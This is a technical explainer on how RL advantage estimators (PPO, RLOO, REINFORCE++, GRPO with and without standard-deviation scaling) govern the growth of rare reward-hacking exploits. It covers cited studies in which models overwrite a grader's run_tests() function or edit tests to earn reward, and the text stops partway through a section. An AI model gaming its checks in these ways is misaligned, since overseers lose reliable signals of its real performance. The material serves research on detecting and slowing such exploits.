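# How PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO without standard-deviation scaling affect the growth of rare reward exploits

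## Rare exploits, advantages and what would count as slowing them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a stage of language-model training in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as programming problems with unit tests. The program, called the verifier, scores many attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

A verifier checks only what its author thought to check, so a response can earn the reward without doing the intended task. Such a response is an exploit, and researchers call the spread of exploits during training reward hacking. An exploit can grow from one response in a thousand to nearly every response. How quickly this happens depends partly on the training algorithm, especially how it turns rewards into advantages, the signed weights that make each response more or less likely. PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++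 and GRPO each do this differently, and some of these differences might hold back a rare exploit. If so, it matters whether they remove the pressure toward the exploit or only slow its growth.

### A loophole in a coding environment

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) build an environment that shows the process on a small scale. They train the open-weight model Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but not that the model may write that function itself. If the response contains a function of that name, the grader runs it instead of its own version. A replacement that does nothing passes. Other replacements print the test values without comparing them to anything, or check only the easy examples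 from the problem statement.

The reward is 3.0 for passing the tests plus 0.5 for code that compiles. An honest solution and an exploit therefore both earn 3.5, while a failed attempt that compiles earns 0.5. Wong and colleagues run the original tests separately to tell exploits from honest solutions, but in the basic runs the result does not affect the reward.

One training step goes as follows:

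1. The trainer draws 16 problems and turns each into a prompt.
2. The model samples G rollouts, that is, G complete responses, for each prompt. The G rollouts for one prompt form a group. Here G is 16, so a step has 256 rollouts.
3. The verifier runs each rollout's code and returns a reward.
4. An estimator converts the rewards into advantages.
5. The optimizer changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantages less probable. Larger advantages have more influence.

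A rare behaviour can grow rapidly because each step samples from the model updated in the previous step. An exploit that gained probability in one step therefore appears more often in the next and receives more positive advantages there.

In an earlier version of the environment, Qwen3-4B overwrote or tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of its responses before training. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one response every four steps. Under GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its responses on held-out problems were exploits, and another 14% overwrote the tests while solving the problem correctly. The 2026 version uses 400 training steps and ten random seeds per experiment. Without countermeasures, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in reward hacking.

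### What a baseline is for

The simplest estimator would weight each response by its raw reward. It would then push up the probability of a failed program with a reward of 0.5, though less strongly than that of a program with a reward of 3.5. Because probabilities must sum to one, programs with higher rewards would on average gain probability at the expense of those with lower rewards, but any single update depends heavily on which responses the model happened to sample.

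A baseline is a reference value that the estimator subtracts from the reward. Suppose the model solves a problem honestly one time in five and every failure compiles. The average reward is then 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1. With 1.1 as the baseline, a success has an advantage of +2.4 and a failure has an advantage of −0.6, so the update directly lowers the probability of failures. The advantage is a more useful signal than the raw reward, which is positive even for failures.

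Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of learning, provided that the baseline does not depend on the response it is judging. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the short proof. Write π for the probability of each possible next token and B for the baseline. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is

B · Σ π ∇log π = B · Σ ∇π = B · ∇(Σ π) = B · ∇1 = 0.

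Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The baseline cancels because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. It still affects how widely individual updates scatter around their average. The proof covers only subtraction, not division by a quantity that depends on the sampled rewards, which several of the algorithms also use.

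### The estimators and the loss they can share

The usual point of comparison is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Wong and colleagues use this version.

The four alternatives calculate advantages differently. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), normally gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this method, from a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues, to training on human preferences. REINFORCE++, introduced in the 2025 paper of the same name by Hu, Liu and colleagues,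 replaces the group's statistics with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, across prompts. GRPO without std, which Liu and colleagues proposed in March 2025 as part of Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

Memory use was one reason to seek alternatives to PPO. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that RLOO reduces the noise of the updates without keeping a critic in memory. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO for a different reason. They observed that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every rollout fails. An exploit that passes where all honest attempts fail would be in such a group, so there is some reason to suspect that the choice of estimator matters for rare exploits in particular.

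An advantage still has to become a change in parameters, and that is the job of the loss. PPO's clipped loss looks at the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the model being updated and its probability when the model sampled it. For a token with advantage A, the update tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip(…) holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. Suppose that a token had probability 0.010 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.012 improves the objective, and raising it further brings no additional gain. For a negative advantage, the gain stops once the probability has fallen to 0.008. This takes away the incentive to go further, but it does not strictly forbid it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes clipping as an approximation to a constraint on how far the model may move.

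Schulman and colleagues introduced clipping so that they could make several updates from one batch of samples without destabilizing the model. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. With no clipping or other penalty, the score was −0.39. Language models seem to need this protection much less, probably because they start from extensive pre-training and change slowly. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and that removing it did not meaningfully change learning. When the trainer makes a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio of new to old token probabilities is exactly 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect.

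An exploit could become common even if the clip were constantly active, because the probability ratio that the clip limits resets to 1 at every training step. If an exploit depended on a single token, and the clip held that token's growth to a factor of 1.2 per step, its probability could still rise from one in a thousand to more than one half in 35 steps.

All of the estimators can supply the advantages for this loss. Hu and colleagues state that REINFORCE++ optimizes the PPO objective with a redefined advantage. Liu and colleagues also keep the PPO objective, though Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by response length as well. Wong and colleagues adapted verl, an open-source training library, for their runs. Its code keeps advantage functions and policy losses in separate registries. One setting selects the estimator, and another turns off standard-deviation scaling in GRPO. A developer can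 therefore compare the estimators while keeping the prompts, verifier and loss the same.

### Rate and end point

"Slowing" an exploit could refer to its rate, which is how fast its probability changes during training, or to its end point, which is the probability it approaches if training runs long enough. A change in the algorithm may affect one without affecting the other.

Both patterns appear in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where models solve arithmetic puzzles in a small code project and can cheat by editing the tests or the puzzle itself. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of cheating examples mainly affected how quickly exploitation grew, and all versions eventually exploited the verifier in about 80% of rollouts. In Qwen2.5-3B,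 the version with 5% levelled off at about 19%, while the versions with more cheating examples reached roughly 45 to 52%. Someone who looked only at early training would see a delay in both models and could not tell whether exploitation would catch up later or level off lower.

Changing the reward may also delay the breakout of reward hacking. When Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, hacking broke out slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant and the final level of exploits barely differed. The model did not discover its first exploit any later, but the first 50 exploits received smaller advantages on average, and the gap between discovery and breakout was longer.

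To make such comparisons easier, onset here means the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. Wong and colleagues use a looser criterion, counting a model as reward hacking once exploits outnumber correct responses or correctness has collapsed. A model that solves 20% of its problems can meet that criterion when just over 20% of its rollouts are exploits, well before onset.

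An estimator slows an exploit if the model makes more progress on the honest task before onset than it would with another estimator. A later onset isn't enough by itself, because anything that slows all learning also delays onset. Suppose onset comes at step 90 with one estimator and at step 180 with another, and the model honestly solves 30% of the problems at both points. The second estimator has only made training longer. If the model had reached 40% before onset, the delay would be useful, because developers could stop training there and have a model that is better at the honest task.

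Removing the pressure toward an exploit is a stricter test than slowing its growth. The test uses the expected push, which is the average change that one update makes to the exploit's logit (its unnormalized log-probability). While the expected push is positive, the average update favours the exploit, and a smaller positive push may only mean that the same growth takes more steps. An estimator removes the pressure only if the expected push is no longer positive or the exploit's final probability falls. The final probability matters because the push can be positive while the exploit is rare and then fade to zero at some intermediate probability, for example if a penalty for drifting from the original model grows strong enough to balance the reward.

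Because every real run stops at some point, it is hard to tell whether a flat curve is a true plateau or just very slow growth. Wong and colleagues faced this uncertainty when some runs on easier training problems showed no reward hacking. They extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps, and the hacking rates hardly changed.

Slowing an exploit may still be useful. In the earlier LeetCode runs, the model found the loophole by about step 100 of 200. An estimator that delayed onset to step 250 without changing the pace of honest learning would have let the run finish with exploits still in the minority. A delay also gives people more time to notice the first exploits in the logs and repair the verifier. Many training schedules, including the one Wong and colleagues use, shrink the updates toward the end of a run, so an exploit that starts late is reinforced by smaller updates.

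But this protection lasts only while the run is short. If the expected push toward the exploit was positive throughout, a model that stops training before onset is still more likely to exploit the verifier than it was at the start, and a later round of training can raise that probability further. Even a small starting probability can be enough. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 examples, of which only 1.2% cheated. The model entered reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero and began exploiting the verifier within 100 steps. Its exploit rate peaked at 80 to 90% during training.

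## Why a rewarded behaviour grows under any of these estimators

The simplest case is a single prompt on which the exploit earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0, because the model cannot yet solve the problem honestly. If we treat all other responses as one alternative, the exploit's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its logit.

### The expected push

A policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage of each sampled response by the derivative of that response's log-probability. With respect to z, the derivative is 1 − p if the model sampled the exploit and −p if it sampled anything else. Suppose that the estimator subtracts a baseline B. The exploit then has an advantage of 1 − B and every other response has −B. The expected push is the average over what the model might sample:

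p · (1 − B) · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (−B) · (−p) = p(1 − p).

The baseline B does not change the expected push towards the exploit. If the exploit has probability p = 0.001, the expected push is 0.000999 whether B is 0 or 0.9. With B = 0, all of it comes from the one rollout in a thousand that is an exploit. With B = 0.9, that rollout has an advantage of only 0.1, but the other 999 have an advantage of −0.9, and making them less likely makes the exploit more likely.

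The same result holds with more than one logit. The cancellation that Liu and colleagues prove for tokens also holds for whole responses, and the baseline may depend on the prompt, a critic's parameters or the other rollouts' rewards. Because the model samples the other rollouts independently, one can hold them fixed, apply the cancellation, and then average over them. GRPO's group mean includes the rollout's own reward, but this only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor.

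Division needs a separate calculation. A reward that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If the group is so large that its measured standard deviation matches this ideal value, the expected push becomes

p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)).

This push is also positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0.001 it is 0.0316, about 32 times the push without division.

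Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a more general test that also covers small groups. With the other rollouts in the group held fixed, let w₁ be the weight that the estimator would give a rollout if it earned the reward, and w₀ the weight if it did not. The expected gradient is the gradient of the success probability multiplied by the average of w₁ − w₀ over the possible outcomes of the other rollouts. The expected update therefore pushes the success probability up as long as success gets a larger weight than failure would, given the same other rollouts. The same reasoning applies when the estimator compares a rollout with a whole batch. An estimator that failed this test would also be useless for learning the intended behaviour.

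### Two growth laws

The push acts on the logit, and a softmax policy converts a small change in the logit into a change in probability by multiplying it by p(1 − p) once more. With a learning rate η and small steps, this gives

- dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]² without division by the standard deviation, and
- dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) with division by its ideal value.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the 3/2-power law for how the probability of a wrong answer falls under GRPO with a perfect verifier. A growing exploit follows the same law with the sign reversed.

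Both laws are very slow at the start. The model has to sample the exploit before an update can reinforce it, and near p = 0 even a sizeable change in the logit moves the probability very little. Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to one half gives the time to become common:

- (1/η) · [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] without division, and
- (1/η) · 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) with ideal division.

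| Starting probability | Time without division (units of 1/η) | Time with ideal division (units of 1/η) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 200 |

Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the time to onset by about ten without dividing by the standard deviation, but only by about three with it. Without the division, an exploit that starts at a frequency of 0.001 spends about 905 of its 1,013 time units below 1%. A plot of its frequency would look almost flat for nine tenths of the time to onset and then rise suddenly, with no change in the algorithm or the verifier.

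The figure of 63 is not a forecast, because it assumes that the group's standard deviation is accurate even when p is 0.001, which would take groups of several thousand rollouts. In a group of 16, a lone success has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while the ideal formula gives it 31.6. The real gap between GRPO with and without standard-deviation scaling is therefore much narrower than the gap between 63 and 1,013.

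The exponents also depend on the policy's update rule. Rad and colleagues show that one factor of p(1 − p) disappears if each update maximizes the average advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Without division by the standard deviation, the law would then be ordinary logistic growth, and the exploit would go from 0.001 to one half in about 7 time units. The learning rate means something different under this rule, so the times are not comparable, but the dependence on starting probability is much weaker. A neural network trained with an adaptive optimizer follows neither version exactly. In both versions, p rises whenever it is between zero and one. PPO's clipping does not change this, since Rad and colleagues calculate that for small steps it leaves the leading term of the growth law unchanged.

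### What the estimators maximize

Davis and Recht use their formula to identify the function that each method maximises. Plain policy gradient maximises the success probability p itself, and GRPO with an ideal standard deviation maximises 2 arcsin √p. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on responses that passed, maximises something close to log p. All three functions increase with p, so their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size. At p = 0.001, the slope is 1 for p, about 32 for the arcsine and 1,000 for the logarithm.

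On a single prompt, each function reaches its maximum when the model puts all its probability on responses that the verifier accepts. Davis and Recht note that this also holds across many prompts if the model is flexible enough. They compare arguing over GRPO and plain policy gradient to arguing over two loss functions for a classifier. They say the choice may affect the optimization path, but they see no reason to prefer any function to p itself.

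In this analysis, a response is correct if the verifier accepts it, so an exploit counts as correct. Maximizing the objective determines the total probability of accepted responses, but not how that probability is divided between real solutions and exploits. A model that always solves the problem and one that always cheats therefore both reach the maximum.

Their result also has a consequence when honest solutions and exploits compete on the same prompt. Let P be the combined probability of both. On average, every estimator in this family moves the parameters along the gradient of P, scaled by a positive multiplier that depends on the estimator. With small steps, changing the estimator changes the model's speed but not its path, so the mixture of honest solutions and exploits at any given P stays the same. On one prompt, then, a slower estimator does not produce more honest progress before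 onset. With many prompts it might, because the multiplier differs from prompt to prompt. Under ideal standard-deviation scaling, the multiplier is about 32 for a prompt with P = 0.001 and 2 for a prompt with P = 0.5. If exploits supply most of the successes on the hard prompts and honest solutions supply most of those on the easier ones, the estimator can change which the model learns first.

### GRPO with a penalty for leaving the reference model

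Many training runs penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. This penalty could plausibly stop a rare exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses GRPO with such a penalty, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that each round of training finds the exact optimum for the current advantages.

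Let p_ref be the reference model's success probability on a prompt and β the strength of the penalty. The success probability p_n after round n satisfies

log( p_n/(1 − p_n) ) = log( p_ref/(1 − p_ref) ) + 1 / ( β √(p_(n−1)(1 − p_(n−1)) + ε) ),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is always positive. The success probability after every round is therefore above p_ref, and so is any value at which the process settles. A strong penalty can keep that value low but cannot bring it down to p_ref. With β = 0.1, the last term is at least about 20, which is enough to take a success probability of one in a thousand almost to 1 in a single exact round.

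Real training only approximates these rounds. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with β = 0.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate approached 100% on some questions and oscillated on others. It hardly changed on questions that the reference model never solved, as the theory predicts. An exploit with a probability of exactly zero would not grow either.

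*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that Mroueh's argument holds for any reward of 0 or 1. GRPO thus amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. But in Mroueh's exact solution, every accepted response to a prompt gains by the same factor. If the reference model uses an exploit on 0.1% of attempts and solves the problem honestly on 20%, the ratio stays at 1 to 200, and the exploit ends at no more than about 0.5% of attempts, up to a fivefold increase. For the exploit to take over on such a prompt, something must favour it over the honest solution.

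### Random verifier errors

The title question of *Rate or Fate?* is whether an unreliable verifier only slows learning or changes its outcome. Rad and colleagues divide responses into right and wrong ones. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability TPR, the true positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability FPR, the false positive rate. Their answer depends on the difference, known as Youden's index:

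J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. Under GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, the difference is J. The sign of J therefore determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, the probability of a wrong answer falls toward zero, and noise only slows the fall. If J is zero, the probability does not change on average, and if J is negative, it rises toward one. Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition. A KL penalty smooths the transition, so the model settles at an intermediate point.

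They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of 8 and no KL penalty, and randomly flipping some of the test verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After two epochs, the average over five runs was 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and between 14.6% and 16.0% at J = 0.3. At J = 0 it was 13.4%, almost unchanged, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. These results are good evidence for the change of direction at J = 0, but weaker evidence that noise does not change the end point, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still well behind.

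The index J is unreliable even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4.

A more basic problem is that the two-class model assigns the same expected advantage to all wrong answers. This is right when errors are random, because every wrong answer then has the same chance of passing and the policy cannot raise its reward by choosing one over another. But an exploit passes every time, so it has the same advantage as an honest solution.

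Suppose a verifier accepts all honest solutions and all exploits and rejects everything else. Its false positive rate is then the share of wrong answers that are exploits. If exploits make up 1% of wrong answers, J is 0.99, and the two-class model predicts nearly undisturbed learning. As the exploit spreads, J falls toward zero but cannot become negative. The two-class model would therefore predict improvement, or at worst stagnation, throughout a run in which exploits replace honest solutions.

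Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier wrongly accepted responses with the trigger "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, so an exploit is learnable partly because it works consistently.

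### Honest solutions with the same reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use three classes instead: honest solutions, exploits (which they call hacks) and rejected responses. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability P in very small steps. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. For each class, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, that is, the direction in parameter space that most increases that logarithm. The log-odds of an exploit against an honest solution then change at the rate

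P(1 − P) · [ (s_exploit − s_honest) · (s_honest − s_rejected) + q ‖s_exploit − s_honest‖² ].

The second term in the brackets is the hack bias. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so this term is never negative. It grows with q if the directions stay the same, which can produce a feedback loop where more exploits create a stronger pull toward exploits.

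The other term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour honest solutions over rejected responses also favour exploits over honest solutions. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, for example, leakage would be positive if learning to write programs that pass also made the model much more likely to write its own test functions. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it slows the exploit's growth.

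When an exploit is rare (q = 0.005), the hack bias is close to zero, so whether the exploit grows relative to honest solutions depends almost entirely on leakage. Leakage comes from the model's internal representation and the kinds of responses it produces. On a single prompt, the choice of estimator does not change the sign of the leakage.

Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated policy whose features they set by hand. The exploit earned the same reward in every run. In the first comparison, they varied only the features of the rejected responses. Each run started with P = 2/3 and q = 0.3, which gave an initial hack bias of 1.2. With a leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell while the reward kept increasing. With −1, correctness rose for longer before falling. With −3, reward and correctness rose together for as long as they were tracked. In a separate comparison,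 they kept the leakage at −1 and varied the initial share of exploits. Correctness fell from the start at q = 0.5 but kept improving at q = 0.1.

In an even simpler case, each class has one response with its own logit. The exploit's probability then grows relative to the honest solution's only if the exploit is already more probable. A rare exploit therefore becomes less probable relative to a common honest solution, even though the average update still raises the exploit's logit. Moya and colleagues caution that a neural network need not behave this way, because its responses share parameters.

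They also ran GRPO, with standard-deviation scaling, on the language model Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace six digits according to a rule table and give the resulting 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. They first fine-tuned the model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% exploiting and 40% rejected. Then they trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight rollouts per prompt.

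On test prompts, the share of accepted responses rose from 69.5% to 99.4%. Correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and exploits rose from 39.1% to 97.2%. All five seeds and a second starting mixture showed the same pattern. At the start, exploits made up 56% of the wrong answers and the verifier accepted every correct answer, so J was about 0.44. The two-class model of Rad and colleagues would therefore predict that correctness rises, which is badly wrong here. The experiment does not compare estimators. It also does not show how a rare exploit behaves, because this one was more common than the honest solution from the start.

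### What verifier feedback cannot guarantee

Moya and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.3 that no correction to training that uses only the training record can be guaranteed to make exploits less probable without also making honest solutions less probable. The training record includes the prompts, the responses, the verifier's labels, and anything that one can compute from these and the model, such as probabilities and gradients. The result therefore applies to any advantage estimator designed to recognize exploits from the pattern of rewards.

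The proof compares two worlds with the same model, prompts and verifier. In the first, the accepted responses in set A are honest and those in set B are exploits. In the second, A contains the exploits and B the honest solutions. The verifier accepts both sets in both worlds, so with the same random choices the training records are identical, and any correction based on the record makes the same update. To succeed, the update must lower the probability of the exploits without lowering that of the honest solutions. That means lowering B but not A in the first world and A but not B in the second, so no update can succeed in both. More data from the same verifier would not help, because the records would remain identical.

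Advantage estimators fit the proposition's conditions, although it does not mention them by name. The average update of any estimator is the plain reward gradient plus a correction. RLOO and REINFORCE++ compute this correction from the rewards. PPO's critic also takes the text as input, but it is trained on the verifier's rewards. In the LeetCode environment, an honest solution and an exploit both receive a reward of 3.5, so swapping which of them is honest would change none of the advantages. Moya and colleagues apply the same argument to the KL penalty and to a penalty on the size of the reward gradient.

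The result rules out only a guarantee that exploits will decline whichever accepted responses are the honest ones. An estimator without this guarantee could still slow the growth of a particular exploit, or even reduce it on a particular task. In one of the simulations, a strong penalty on the reward gradient made exploits decline without loss of correct responses for just under a quarter of the recorded time, whereas plain training never did. When the exploits and correct responses were swapped, the same penalty never succeeded, and plain training succeeded throughout.

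An estimator that gives less weight to lone successes might help in practice, but it would hold back the first honest solution to a hard problem just as it would an exploit that appears once in a thousand rollouts. Whether this is a good trade depends on which kind of rare success is more common in the training data, and the rewards do not contain that information.

In their language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues directly checked the correctness of a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 checks per run, and used the results to correct the updates. The model finished with 95.2% correct answers, compared with 2.2% without this correction.

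## Leave-one-out baselines and GRPO without the standard deviation

RLOO, GRPO and GRPO without the standard deviation all compare a rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt. Their advantages depend only on the G rewards in the group, so we can calculate exactly how each method's advantages change when a single rollout contains an exploit.

Write R_i for the reward of rollout i and M for the mean of all G rewards. The advantages are

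- RLOO: A_i = R_i − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards)/(G − 1)
- GRPO without std: A_i = R_i − M
- GRPO: A_i = (R_i − M)/σ, where σ = √( (1/G) Σ (R_j − M)² ).

The leave-one-out baseline comes from *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* by Kool, van Hoof and Welling. When a model samples several responses to one input, the mean reward of the others can serve as an unbiased baseline for each response, with no extra sampling. The group mean M also includes the response's own reward. If that reward rises from 0 to 1, M rises by 1/G, so the advantage rises by (G − 1)/G instead of 1. Liu and colleagues show that multiplying the advantages of GRPO without std by G/(G − 1) gives exactly those of RLOO. For groups of 8, RLOO is therefore the same as GRPO without std with a learning rate about 14% higher.

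### The push from k successes

Now let the rewards be 0 or 1, with k of the G rollouts rewarded. For now, assume again that the exploit is the only way to earn the reward.

| Estimator | Advantage of a rewarded rollout | Advantage of an unrewarded rollout | Push on the rewarded class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | (G − k)/(G − 1) | −k/(G − 1) | k(G − k)/(G(G − 1)) |
| GRPO without std | (G − k)/G | −k/G | k(G − k)/G² |
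| GRPO | √((G − k)/k) | −√(k/(G − k)) | √(k(G − k))/G |

The last column is the average change in the exploit's logit, before multiplying by the learning rate. With advantages A₊ for rewarded and A₋ for unrewarded rollouts, and the same derivatives as before, the average over the group is

(1/G) · [ k · A₊ · (1 − p) − (G − k) · A₋ · p ].

Under all three estimators, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so (G − k)A₋ = −kA₊. Substituting this leaves kA₊/G, and inserting A₊ from the table gives the last column. For a given k, the push doesn't depend on p, which only affects how many exploits the group is likely to contain. The push is zero when k is 0 or G.

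Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a version of this that holds for any model, not only one with a single logit. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the rewarded rollouts, and s₋ the same average over the unrewarded ones. The GRPO update for the prompt is then exactly

σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

Subtracting the mean reward, without dividing by σ, gives an update of σ²(s₊ − s₋). Dividing by σ cancels one factor, so GRPO's standard update is proportional to σ. RLOO doesn't divide by σ, and its update is G/(G − 1) times the undivided one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) also derives these weights for RLOO and GRPO.

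The previous section showed that the average update has the same direction under all the estimators. With pass-or-fail rewards, the updates from these three also have the same direction for each group and differ only in size. Bay and Yearick's identity applies to the first update on a fresh batch and does not account for clipping or the KL penalty.

### A lone success

A rare exploit nearly always appears as a lone success. Its advantage is as follows:

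| Group size G | RLOO | GRPO without std | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.98 | 7.94 |

When one rollout in a group of G has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, RLOO gives the successful rollout a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, whatever the group size. Under GRPO its advantage is √(G − 1), which grows with the group because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and this shrinks as the number of failures increases.

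Some implementations, and the analysis of GRPO in *SPPO* (2026), use the unbiased standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G. The advantage of a lone success is then (G − 1)/√G, which is 2.47, 3.75 and 7.88 for the three group sizes. The difference is too small to matter here.

Published comparisons use very different group sizes. Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO with two or four rollouts per prompt. With two rollouts and pass-or-fail rewards, RLOO and GRPO give identical advantages of +1 and −1. With four, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of only 1.7. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, which raises that advantage to nearly 8. A finding that the choice between RLOO and GRPO hardly matters in small groups may therefore not hold for large ones.

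A successful rollout's GRPO advantage falls quickly as more rollouts in its group succeed. In a group of 16 with the unbiased standard deviation, it is 3.75 for one success, 1.68 for each of four and 0.97 for each of eight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used this pattern to allocate a limited number of expensive correctness checks. They trained in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment with standard-deviation scaling, starting from a model that already produced exploits in 24% of its rollouts. About a third of the passing rollouts were checked, and an exploit that failed the check received a reward of −2.5. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first reduced exploits to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. When groups were checked in random order under the same budget rule, exploits still made up 36 to 52% of rollouts in the last ten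 of 40 steps.

This fits the formula, since it implies that groups with few passes drove much of the growth. But the result also depended on the size of the penalty. When a caught exploit only received the reward of a failed program, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random groups.

### Growth from one in a thousand

If p is far below 1/G, the chance that a group contains the exploit is about Gp, and a group that contains it almost always contains it once. A lone success produces a push of 1/G under RLOO and √(G − 1)/G under GRPO. Multiplying by Gp gives the expected push:

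- p under RLOO,
- p · (G − 1)/G under GRPO without std, and
- p · √(G − 1) under GRPO.

All three are proportional to p. Converting the change in the logit into a change in probability brings in another factor of about p, as before, so the exploit grows as

dp/dt = η c p²,

where c is 1, (G − 1)/G or √(G − 1). Under this law 1/p falls at the constant rate ηc. Take groups of 8 and an exploit that starts at p = 0.001. For p to reach 1/8, where the average group contains one exploit, 1/p has to fall from 1,000 to 8. This takes 992/c units of 1/η:

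- 992 units under RLOO,
- 1,134 under GRPO without std, and
- 375 under GRPO.

The approximation is good. Integrating the exact averages over all values of k gives 1,002, 1,145 and 381. Nearly all of the time is spent in this range, because RLOO needs only about 11 more units to climb from 1/8 to one half.

In groups of 8, dropping the division thus slows the growth of the rare exploit by a factor of about three, but it does not change the shape of the curve. Under the large-group law in the previous section, the push is proportional to √p, which makes GRPO much less sensitive to the starting probability. In groups of 8, however, an exploit that starts at 0.0001 takes ten times as long as one that starts at 0.001, with or without the division. The √p behaviour appears only when the typical group contains several exploits. For p = 0.001, Bay and Yearick's formula estimates that a group needs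 about 2,500 rollouts to reach 95% of the large-group push, though they note that it underestimates the number needed when p is so extreme. A group of 8 reaches about 8% of that push.

The ratio of the expected push under GRPO to that under RLOO stays fairly steady even after the exploit has become common. For groups of 8, it is 2.64 at p = 0.001, 2.47 at p = 0.05 and 1.86 at p = 0.5. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of this size, standard-deviation scaling behaves much like a higher learning rate.

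### How much of the slowdown survives a higher learning rate

Slowing an exploit threefold would help little if honest learning also slowed threefold. Part of the slowdown does affect both. For pass-or-fail rewards, σ is at most one half, so removing the division by σ at least halves every update.

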